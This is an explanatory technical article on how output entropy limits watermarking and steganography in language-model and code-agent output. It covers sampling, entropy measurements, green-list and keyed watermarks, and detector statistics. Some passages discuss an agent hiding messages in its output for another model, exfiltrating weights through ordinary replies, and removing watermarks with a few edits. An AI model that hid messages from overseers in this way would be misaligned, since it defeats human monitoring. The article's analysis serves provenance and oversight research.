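# Output entropy as a limit on watermarks and hidden messages in agent-written code

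## Tokens, entropy, watermarks and hidden messages

Output entropy measures how uncertain a language model's next piece of text is. It limits two techniques for putting extra information into a model's text. Watermarking leaves a pattern that someone with a secret key can later test for, usually to learn whether a particular model produced the text. Steganography hides a message in ordinary-looking content, so that only the intended reader knows it is there. Both need places where the model could acceptably have written something else. Code has fewer such places than prose because the language's rules and the preceding lines determine much of a program. Entropy therefore matters in practice for code agents, language models that work on software in many steps by reading files, running tools and writing code.

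### From scores to a token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a score z_i for token i and a setting T called the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sampling software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again with the longer text.

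One common way to make the draw is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generate a random number between 0 and 1, and pick the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes this method step by step. The number comes from a pseudorandom generator, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same token every time. Whoever supplies the number therefore controls which token is picked, and both watermarks and hidden messages can exploit that.

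Temperature stretches or flattens the distribution. Take a model with only two candidate tokens, whose scores are 2 and 0:

| Temperature | Probability of the first token | Probability of the second token | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.84 |

As the temperature T approaches 0, the top-scoring token takes all the probability. In practice, output is not fully repeatable even at T = 0, because small differences in floating-point arithmetic can shift the scores from run to run. Anthropic warned that output could vary at this setting in the reference for its older models.

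Users cannot always change the temperature. Anthropic's *migration guide* lists any non-default temperature as an error on Claude Opus 5, and Real Python reports that some other current reasoning models also reject such values. For these models, only the company that runs the model, not its customers, can raise the temperature to make room for a watermark.

### Entropy

Claude Shannon's formula condenses a whole distribution into one number:

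H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on watermarks for generated code, computes the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at every step.

If two tokens each have probability 0.5, each contributes 0.5 × 1 to the sum, and the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If one token has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, the likely token contributes 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.014, and the unlikely one contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.066, for a total of about 0.08 bits. The total is low because the rare token, though very informative when it appears, appears on average only once in a hundred draws. When a single token is certain, the entropy is 0. A vocabulary of 100,000 equally likely tokens would give 16.6 bits per step, far more than any useful model produces.

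The entropy of a complete output is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each averaged over the possible preceding text. A hundred steps that each choose between two options at odds of 99 to 1 have about 8 bits of entropy in total, compared with 100 bits for a hundred fair coin flips.

Summed token entropy may not show where the model had a choice. Suppose a function could equally well use a loop or a one-line expression, and the opening token determines the rest. Nearly every token then looks forced, even though the program could have been written in two ways. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that watermarks applied one token at a time do poorly on constrained tasks, even though the possible whole sequences still vary enough to carry a watermark.

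### What a code agent writes

A code agent reads the state of a software project, prompts a language model for the next step, runs a tool, records the result and repeats. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible steps into exploring directories, searching for names, reading files, critical work such as editing code and running tests, and finally submitting. When a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a date parser, the model writes several other kinds of text before the user gets the patch.

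An agent's explanations and reasoning are ordinary prose, with many ways to say the same thing. But this freedom varies from token to token. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the least uncertain 60% of reasoning tokens contribute almost no entropy. Code comments are also prose, but they are shorter and tied to the lines they describe.

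The code itself has to parse and work. An opening bracket needs a closing one, and later references to a variable must use its existing name. A programmer or model has more freedom when first choosing that name. Lee and colleagues found that names made up most of the high-entropy tokens in their generated Python, while indentation made up almost none.

Tool calls leave the model even less choice. A tool call is a machine-readable request to run a function, with a name and arguments, commonly in JSON, a text format that puts labelled values inside braces. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a function called get_weather with one required argument, location, whose description includes the sample value "San Francisco, CA". If a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the definition determines the function's name, the argument's label, the quotation marks and the braces,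 and the sample shows how to write the city. Little remains for the model to decide once it has begun the call. The model has more choice if the user leaves the city out, because it may then ask for it or guess.

An agent also chooses among actions, such as whether to read all or part of a file and whether to search before reading. These choices can carry a watermark even when the wording of each call is nearly fixed. Entropy also varies during a run. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that it rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call in the agents it examined.

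### Watermarks and hidden messages

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes a watermark as three algorithms. The first generates the keys, the second replaces the language model and returns marked responses to prompts, and the third checks whether a text is marked. The provider keeps the marking key secret. It may also keep the verification key secret, for example to filter its own output from future training data, or publish it so that anyone can check a text.

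Lin and colleagues name several properties of a good watermarking scheme. Robustness means that mild edits do not remove the mark. Soundness means that the detector does not flag text written without knowledge of the keys. Undetectability, the strictest standard for output quality, means that no feasible computation can tell the marked model's output from the ordinary model's without the keys. None of these properties prevents someone who has studied marked text from forging the mark on something the model never wrote, for instance to frame the model's owner. The paper contributes a scheme that prevents such forgery.

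*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces steganography through the Prisoners' Problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1984. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but a warden, Eve, reads every letter and blocks anything suspicious. Encryption would protect the details of the plan but reveal that Alice and Bob had something to hide. Alice instead uses a key she shares with Bob to embed her message in an innocent-looking letter, and Bob uses the same key to extract it.

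Alice could be an attacker who takes over the servers that run a model and smuggles out its weights, the numbers that make up the model, inside ordinary replies. Rinberg and colleagues worry about this case. Alice could also be an agent that chooses its words to hide a message for another model.

| | Watermark | Hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | The provider, and anyone it allows to run the check | The sender and the chosen receiver |
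| What the reader must learn | Usually one answer: did this model write it? | The content of the message |
| Who must not notice | Nobody in some schemes; everyone without the key in an undetectable one | Anyone who watches the channel |
| What an opponent tries to do | Remove the mark, or forge it | Discover that a message exists |

Watermarking and steganography overlap. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) distinguishes a zero-bit watermark, which shows only whether text carries the mark, from an L-bit watermark, which carries a message of L bits. Six bits are enough to tell 64 deployments of an agent apart. Rinberg and colleagues place both techniques on one spectrum, treating steganography as a watermark repeated until it spells out a message. In practice, the two still differ in how much false alarms matter. Detecting a watermark in the wrong text can lead to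 a false accusation, whereas Lin and colleagues' definition of steganography sets no limit on false alarms.

Christian Cachin gave the standard test of secrecy for hidden messages in 1998. Let P_c be the distribution of ordinary texts and P_s the distribution of texts with messages inside. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P_c ‖ P_s) = Σ P_c(x) log [P_c(x) / P_s(x)],

is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, and then Eve can do no better than guess. A later definition asks only that no efficient test succeeds, which is also what undetectability asks of a watermark.

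A model can meet this test because its output is already random. Suppose two tokens are equally likely at some step. Alice encrypts her message, which makes its bits look like coin flips, and writes the first token for a 0 and the second for a 1. Bob runs the same model on the same prompt, sees that the two tokens were equally likely, and reads off the bit. To Eve, the choice looks like a coin flip whether or not it carries a message. A watermarker can choose tokens in a similar way using numbers computed from the secret key, and later test whether a text agrees with those numbers more often than it would by chance.

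Capacity is the number of hidden bits an output can carry under stated conditions. If the distribution must stay the same and nobody edits the text, capacity is at most the entropy of the output, and Rinberg and colleagues note that steganographic schemes come close to this limit. Watermarks carry far fewer bits when they must survive editing and the marker and detector share only a small key. Rinberg and colleagues put the best of these at about one bit per block of text, where a block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy.

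### How researchers score a detector

A watermark detector normally gives each text a score and flags those that score at or above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of marked texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts it flags.

Suppose four marked programs score 9, 7, 5 and 2, and four human-written ones score 4, 3, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 5, the detector flags three of the four marked programs and none of the human-written ones, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 0%. With a threshold of 2, it flags all four marked programs but also half of the human-written ones.

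AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly picked marked text scores higher than a randomly picked unmarked one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In the example, the marked program scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives 0.875. A detector with a good AUROC can still be unusable if most real files are human-written, because a false positive rate of 5% on 10,000 human-written files wrongly flags 500 of them. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the true positive rate with false positives held below 5%.

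A watermark in code is useful only if the program still works, so we also need to measure whether it does. Pass@1 is the expected share of programming problems that a model solves in a single attempt, judged by running tests. Researchers usually estimate it from repeated attempts at each problem. If a model passes the tests on 40 of 40 attempts at one problem, 20 of 40 at another and none at a third, its pass@1 over the three is 50%.

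### When there is little to choose

Lin and colleagues give a rule, taken from earlier work by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, for a simplified model whose only tokens are 0 and 1. Suppose the model would write a 1 with probability p, and the scheme has a random-looking bit c to embed. If c is 1, the scheme raises the probability of a 1 by p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. If c is 0, it lowers the probability by the same amount. Over many random bits the shifts cancel, so the output keeps its usual distribution. When entropy is low, p is close to 0 or 1, so the shift is small and the signal is weak.

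At p = 0.5, the model writes c, so the reader recovers the bit. At p = 0.99, the probability of writing a 1 is 100% when c is 1 and 98% when c is 0, so a reader who sees a 1 learns almost nothing about c.

A watermarker can bias token choices more strongly and let the distribution change, but in code this soon does damage. According to *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026), a strong bias risks breaking tokens the program depends on, while a weak one leaves too little evidence for a detector. A sender of hidden messages who forces unlikely tokens also leaves evidence the warden can detect. Better models do not obviously help, since *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) reports that the lower entropy of modern models' predictions further shrinks the space for hidden text.

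Watermarks and hidden messages both depend on the model's free choices, so code that leaves few such choices has less room for either. This makes it harder to establish which agent wrote the code, but it also limits what an agent can conceal there. That limit is probably weaker than the trouble with watermarks suggests, because a hidden message that nobody edits needs far less entropy per bit than a watermark designed to survive editing.

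## How predictable code, tool calls and structured outputs are

In 2012, well before language models wrote much code, Abram Hindle and colleagues published evidence that code is predictable in *On the Naturalness of Software*. They trained n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it, on ten Java projects and on English text. They measured cross-entropy, the average surprise per token, in bits, on text the model was not trained on. With more context, English levelled off at a little under 8 bits, while some of the Java fell below 2. A model trained on one project predicted other projects less well, so the regularity came from each project's conventions as well as from Java's grammar.

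Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts existing text. The model's own uncertainty as it writes is what limits a watermark or hidden message, and that uncertainty can be lower or higher than the cross-entropy.

### Measurements in code

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is in nats rather than bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Neither of the two studies of generated code below states which logarithm it used. Machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms, so their figures are treated here as nats and converted to bits. If the original figures were already in bits, the true values are about 30% lower than those given here.

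Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search*, asked two open-weight models for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. They requested seven operations, such as matrix multiplication, in six programming languages or representations, and changed nothing else in the prompt. At every code token they recorded the model's whole next-token distribution. Averaged over the seven operations, the entropies per token in bits were:

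| Representation | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| HIP | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| SYCL | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| OpenCL | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Triton | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| TVM IR | 0.14 | 0.23 |

A choice between two tokens at odds of 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.08 bits. At 0.08 bits per token, a kernel of 1,000 tokens has about 80 bits of entropy in total, and at the highest rate in the table it has about 230.

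The model affects certainty about as much as the language does. For all seven operations, both models were less certain in TVM IR, the internal language of the TVM compiler, than in Nvidia's CUDA. Redko and colleagues point out that TVM IR is rarer in public code, but say the experiment does not identify the cause.

Some of the extra entropy may come from the model's uncertainty about what is correct. When Redko and colleagues had models revise their kernels over five rounds of feedback, the share that compiled and gave correct results generally rose for CUDA and fell for TVM IR. A watermark that biases the model's choice of token where it is uncertain in this way could easily lead it to make a mistake.

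Entropy is also spread unevenly across a program, which an average doesn't show. A mean of 0.08 bits could come from 8 tokens in every 100 with 1 bit each and 92 with none. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) examined the spread in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model and sampled more than 210,000 tokens from it at temperature 1. Over 80% of the tokens had less than 0.22 bits of entropy, which corresponds to a choice between two options with probabilities of about 96% and 4%. A small minority had more than 0.87 bits, which corresponds to probabilities of about 71% and 29%.

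The near-certain tokens were mostly module headers, port lists and white space. The uncertain ones controlled branching and timing, and some of them were keywords. Entropy depends on a token's position, so the keyword `begin` can be almost certain in one place and uncertain in another.

Prose is far less predictable. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) used small open models to estimate the entropy of web pages and other texts, and its estimates for long web texts are about half a bit per character or less. At 4.79 characters per token, that is up to roughly 2.4 bits per token, at least ten times the kernel figures. The comparison is loose because these models were predicting existing English, while the kernel models were writing their own code. The paper also found that as the context grew longer, the models became almost certain of a growing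 share of tokens. An agent deep in a task also has a long context, which may make even its prose more predictable.

### What a schema leaves open

A structured output has to fit a fixed format, such as JSON that follows a schema, a formal list of permitted fields and value types. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt and hope for the best. Constrained decoding enforces it:

1. The software turns the schema into a grammar and keeps track of which valid outputs the text so far could still become.
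2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software finds the tokens that could continue the text towards a valid output, and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity.
4. Softmax gives those other tokens a probability of 0 and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1.
5. The sampler draws a token, the software updates its record, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete.

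If A is the set of allowed tokens and p_i is the model's original probability for token i, the new probability is

q_i = p_i / Σ_{j in A} p_j for tokens in A, and 0 for all others.

Suppose a weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as its unit, and each unit is one token. Without this constraint, the model gives "celsius" a probability of 60%, "fahrenheit" 30%, "kelvin" 8% and "rankine" 2%, for an entropy of 1.37 bits. Enforcing the constraint removes "kelvin" and "rankine", raises the other two to 66.7% and 33.3%, and lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits. Where the grammar allows only one token, as it often does for brackets, quotation marks and required field names, the entropy is 0 whatever the model's original probabilities were.

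Masking can also raise the entropy of a step. If the model gave 98% probability to "kelvin" and 1% to each of the two permitted units, masking "kelvin" would raise the entropy from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, though either remaining answer would probably be wrong. After masking, the entropy of any step is at most log₂ of the number of allowed tokens.

A search tool might have two required arguments, `pattern` and `path`, and two optional ones, `case_sensitive` and `max_results`. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields. There are 2 possible orders with no optional field, 6 for each choice of one optional field, and 24 with both, for a total of 38 arrangements, or at most 5.2 bits. Some enforcement software fixes the order of the fields, which leaves only the 4 choices of which optional fields to include, or at most 2 bits. A model reaches these maximums only if it picks every arrangement equally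 often, so one that habitually follows the schema's order and omits optional fields stays far below them.

The argument values vary much more in entropy. A true-or-false value carries at most 1 bit, and the task usually determines the path of the file to search. A search pattern leaves some choice of wording. When an agent edits a file through a tool call, the new code is inside an argument, so the call has all the entropy of the code plus a little for its wrapping. These are counts of what a format permits. Redko and colleagues and Shi and Gao measured code, not tool calls, so their averages should not be used for a short call whose only free part is a file path.

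### One function, three quantities

People who discuss how much freedom a program offers may mean the entropy per token, the entropy of the whole sequence, or the number of programs that behave the same way. One small function shows how far these can diverge. The task is to check whether two integers have opposite signs, counting zero as positive. The model has written the header, with arguments x and y, and finishes the function in one of these ways:

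| Body | Probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `return (x ^ y) < 0` | 1/2 | 8 |
| `return (x < 0) != (y < 0)` | 1/4 | 12 |
| `return (y < 0) != (x < 0)` | 1/4 | 12 |

In the table, each word, number or operator counts as one token. The `^` operator compares the two numbers bit by bit, and its result is negative if and only if exactly one of them is negative. The three bodies therefore always return the same answer.

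The entropy of the whole sequence is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Adding the entropy contributed by each token gives the same total. The first two tokens, `return` and the opening bracket, are certain. The third is x with probability ¾ and y with probability ¼, which gives 0.81 bits. If it is x, the next token is `^` two times in three and `<` otherwise. That choice has 0.92 bits of entropy, but the model reaches it only three-quarters of the time, so it adds 0.69 bits. Every other token is determined by the ones before it and adds nothing.

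All of the body's entropy is at two token positions. The body has 10 tokens on average, so the entropy per token is 0.15 bits, about the same as Qwen3-Coder-Next's average in CUDA.

Any program has infinitely many equivalents, since anyone can rename its arguments, add comments or insert variables that do nothing. A watermark that steers the model's sampling can use only the 1.5 bits, whereas a tool that rewrites finished code can use versions the model would never have written.

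Some of the entropy can also come from programs that behave differently. The line `return x * y < 0` resembles the other three solutions, but for 0 and −1 it returns False where they return True. If the model sometimes writes that line, its sequence entropy may go up, even though choosing the line to encode information would change what the program does.

### Knowing the task

The same function is harder to predict for a reader who does not know what it is for. Write X for the code and T for the task. Averaged over tasks, learning the task can only lower the entropy of the code or leave it unchanged:

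H(X) − H(X | T) = I(X; T) ≥ 0

Here H(X | T) is the entropy that remains once the task is known, and I(X; T), the mutual information, is the number of bits the task reveals about the code. Knowing the task removes much of the uncertainty about what the code is for, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about how to write the solution.

In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) had CodeLlama-7B, an open coding model, solve 500 problems from MBPP, a collection of beginner-level Python tasks with human solutions. They then used the same model to compute the mean token entropy of the human and generated code, once with the problem statement in front and once without it. The entropies of the two kinds of code overlapped heavily without the statement but separated with it.

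The researchers look most closely at individual tokens in a version of the opposite-signs function. They renamed it from `opposite_Signs` to `func` because the old name revealed its purpose. CodeLlama-7B then predicted the tokens less confidently when it wasn't given the task than when it was.

Across code from seven models, mean entropy calculated without the task distinguished generated code from human code with an average AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. Including the original task raised the average to 0.92. On APPS, a collection of longer problems, it raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.92. Ashkenazi and colleagues got nearly the same results, 0.92 on average and 0.90 on APPS, when CodeLlama guessed a one-line task from the code, so finished code evidently reveals most of the information about its purpose that detection requires.

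The user has already set the agent's task, so the relevant entropy is H(X | T), the entropy of the output given the task. Measuring a finished file without the prompt will usually overestimate how much choice the agent had. Measuring human-written code also overestimates it, since human code had the higher entropy in these tests once the task was known.

### What training does to entropy

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. It minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If programmers in some situation write a loop 60% of the time and a one-line expression 40% of the time, a perfectly trained model assigns them the same probabilities.

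Base models, which this stage produces, have recently become much better at predicting code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of log-perplexity, another name for this cross-entropy loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each correct token, so its unit is nats (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 models, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.03 bits per token per year until early 2026 and by about 0.23 bits per token per year after that (converted from nats).

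A model with well-calibrated probabilities has an average entropy equal to its loss, so a fall of this size suggests that newer models also have lower entropy when they write similar code. The exact slope is less certain. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, the test set is small and the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, though, well before the loss began to fall faster.

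These figures cover only pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and be a helpful assistant. Reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, usually lowers entropy further because it rewards the model for good answers, not for reproducing the variety of its training text.

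In one common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. The best possible distribution under that rule is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where π₀(x) is the starting probability of output x, r(x) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose half of a model's programs work and earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and β is 0.2. The working programs then gain a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and their share rises from 50% to 99.3%. The entropy of the choice between working and broken code falls from 1 bit to 0.06.

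Eliminating broken programs doesn't remove any useful choices. Under the formula, two working programs with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so the loop and the one-line expression would both survive. But actual training learns from a limited number of samples, and a solution that happens to appear more often among the successes gets more reinforcement, which makes it more common still. Rewarding tidy or conventional code also tends to reduce variety. Entropy therefore usually falls, but this isn't inevitable, because developers can add a term that rewards variety.

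The method that Shi and Gao propose ranks the tokens in each response by entropy and updates the model only at the uncertain ones, those above a chosen cut-off. If training makes these tokens more certain, it removes choice where Verilog had most of it.

Comparisons between model output and human English are weaker evidence for this effect. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) estimated 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word for essays by 18 models and 0.72 for written American English. The study has no base models to compare with the tuned ones. Its values also look too low, since Scheibner and colleagues' estimates imply a few bits per word. At the highest temperature, its method returned negative entropies, which are impossible.

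### Where code stays free

Lee and colleagues found most of their high-entropy tokens in names, but a name adds entropy only when it is first chosen. If a model picks a variable's name from eight equally likely candidates, it makes a 3-bit choice, and later uses of the variable add nothing. A function's entropy therefore does not grow in proportion to its length. An agent working in an existing project has even fewer candidates, because it has to call existing functions by their current names.

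The model can word comments freely, but comments make the code after them easier to predict. Ashkenazi and colleagues treat a comment as a small task description inside the program, and their detector worked better when they left comments out of the entropy average but kept them in the context. Moving a decision from the code into a comment may therefore add some entropy to the comment and remove some from the code.

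Statements that don't depend on each other can go in any order. Five independent import lines have 120 possible orders, or at most 6.9 bits of entropy, but a formatting tool that sorts imports reduces this to zero.

The choice of algorithm can change a whole function, yet much of the function's entropy may be in the few tokens where the alternatives diverge. Models also do not always vary their output as much as a task allows. Redko and colleagues had two models write CUDA kernels for ten input sizes at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.8, and let them choose settings such as how many threads work together. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, and this concentration changed little with input size or temperature. Many different settings give correct results, but they affect speed, and the models' habitual choices made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower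 than the best setting.

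## Why a watermark needs entropy, and how much

A watermark detector measures how well a text agrees with a secret key. A token that the model was going to write anyway agrees with the key only by chance, so all the evidence comes from tokens where the model could have written something else. The smaller the share of such tokens, the longer the text the detector needs, and with most methods, halving the share quadruples the required length.

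### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the method that Lee and colleagues later adapted for code. At each step the software favours a different, random-looking part of the vocabulary, the green list:

1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number. In the private version of the method, a secret key also goes into this calculation.
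3. The number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
5. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the sampler draws a token.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds relative to any red token by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If a green token and a red token are equally likely, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the green token has a 1% chance and the red one 99%, the green token's probability rises only to 7%. This small rise adds little evidence for the detector, but it makes the model write the unlikely token seven times as often, which in code may introduce a bug.

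A stricter version of the method never uses red tokens. This leaves a very strong mark, but it also bans tokens that the text needs. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the model cannot write the name if "Obama" happens to be red at that point.

To check a text, the detector recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It does not need the model. With G green tokens out of T, the score is

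z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Text written without the key has γT green tokens on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of green tokens. A threshold of z = 4 should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. If half the vocabulary is green, 16 green tokens in a row are enough to reach that threshold.

That false positive rate is only approximate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score test flags more unmarked text than the formula predicts. Repetition makes this worse, because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so a human text that repeats a green pair many times can look marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each distinct pair only once. Code often repeats pairs, so this leaves the detector fewer tokens to count than the file's length suggests.

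Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the line `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]` to show where the method struggles. Once the line has begun, a person and a model would both finish it this way, so no detector can tell from the text alone which of them wrote it. Changing the line to add a mark would make the code worse.

### Spike entropy

Shannon entropy does not directly predict how many green tokens a text will have. For this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues define the spike entropy of a distribution p, with a setting m called the modulus:

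S(p, m) = Σ p_k / (1 + m·p_k)

Spike entropy is the sum of the token probabilities after each is reduced by an amount that grows with the probability. It is lowest, at 1/(1 + m), when one token is certain, and highest, at N/(N + m), when all N tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

The modulus depends on the watermark's settings. Writing α for e^δ, it is m = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ). If the average spike entropy of a text is at least S, the expected number of green tokens is at least

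γαTS / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the modulus is 0.76 and the guarantee works out as follows:

| Next-token distribution | Shannon entropy in bits | Spike entropy | Guaranteed green share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0 | 0.568 | 50.0% |
| Two tokens at odds of 99 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.574 | 50.6% |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1 | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| 50,000 equally likely tokens | 15.6 | 1.000 | 88.1% |

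When the model is certain of the next token, the guaranteed share of green tokens equals the share in unmarked text. For other tokens, the bound is lower than the actual share. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, to continue about 500 news-like texts for 200 tokens each. The average spike entropy was 0.807, which gives a bound of at least 142 green tokens per text on average. The actual average was 159.5, and a z-score of 4 requires just over 128 green tokens.

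The detector caught 98.4% of these texts. All the misses were in the most predictable quarter, the texts with the lowest spike entropy, and it caught all 375 of the others. One missed text had a z of −1.13 and a spike entropy of 0.58, close to the minimum, because the model had reproduced a news story almost word for word. Another was full of dates and times in a fixed format, which resembles structured output more than prose.

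### What forced tokens cost

A simple example shows how quickly the required length grows. Half the vocabulary is green. Some tokens are free, meaning that the model has many equally good alternatives, and a δ of about 2.2 makes these tokens green 90% of the time. The other tokens are forced and are green half the time by chance.

If a share f of the T tokens is free, the text has on average 0.4fT more green tokens than unmarked text. The standard deviation is √T/2, so

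z = 0.8f√T, and a z of 4 takes T = 25/f² tokens.

| Share of free tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 625 |
| 10% | 2,500 |
| 5% | 10,000 |

In the 625-token text, one token in five is free. The 125 free tokens yield 112.5 green ones on average, and the 500 forced tokens yield 250. The total of 362.5 is four standard deviations, or 50 tokens, above the 312.5 expected by chance. This text has five times as many free tokens as the 25-token text but the same z, because the forced tokens add noise to the count but no evidence. A detector that could count only the free tokens would need just 25 of them, or a 125-token text, which is why later schemes for code try to exclude forced tokens.

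At these lengths, the average score reaches the threshold of 4, so roughly half of marked texts would still fall below it. Reliable detection requires somewhat longer texts.

Forced tokens also make the watermark easier to remove. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a z-score of 4 requires 564 green tokens. If every token is free, the text has about 900 green tokens, and an attacker has to eliminate more than 330 of them to get below that threshold. If one in five is free, the text has about 580, and eliminating 17 is enough. In this method, each edit can eliminate two green tokens, because it changes one token and also the green list for the next. An attacker who knew the lists could therefore remove the watermark from the second text with about nine edits.

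### Keyed randomness

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, proposed a watermark that leaves them unchanged in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). The software still samples from the model's distribution, but it takes its random numbers from a function with a secret key. The key holder can later check whether the text matches those numbers.

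For each token i, the key and the last few tokens determine a number r_i between 0 and 1. If several tokens are equally likely, the software writes the one with the highest number. In general, it writes the token with the highest value of

r_i^(1/p_i)

where p_i is the model's probability for that token. This rule picks each token with exactly its original probability. To see why, take −ln(r_i)/p_i, which is smallest when the value above is largest. It behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random at an average rate of p_i, and the chance that a given alarm rings first is its share of the total rate, which is p_i.

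In unmarked text, the numbers attached to the written tokens average 0.5. In marked text, the number for a written token that had probability p averages 1/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for a token at 50% and 0.5025 for one at 99%. A token with probability 1 is chosen whatever its number is, so its number averages 0.5, as in unmarked text.

Aaronson said that a few hundred tokens gave the prototype a reasonable signal. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), he added that it scored runs of five tokens, so the mark survives local edits that leave most runs intact, but not translation or paraphrasing by another model. OpenAI never deployed the prototype. Aaronson later said in *Theory and AI Alignment* that if good answers to a prompt have no entropy, no such scheme can watermark them.

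Google uses a related method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks a token by running a tournament:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to make a seed.
2. From the seed, it computes several functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.
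3. It draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution, two for a tournament of one round, four for two rounds, eight for three. The same token can appear more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher value under the first function survives, and chance settles ties.
5. It pairs the survivors again and uses the next function, until one token is left. The model writes that token.

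The detector recomputes the functions and averages their values over the whole text. Marked text should have more 1s than unmarked text.

The effect of a single round is easy to work out. If both candidates are the same token, the winner has a 1 half the time. If they are different tokens, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, which makes three times in four. The winner's chance of a 1 is therefore

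½ + ¼(1 − C), with C = Σ p_i²

C is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws give the same token. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes this quantity and the corresponding measure of entropy. If two tokens are equally likely, the winner has a 1 with probability 62.5%. At odds of 99 to 1, this probability falls to 50.5%. If one token is certain, every candidate is the same, so the probability is 50%.

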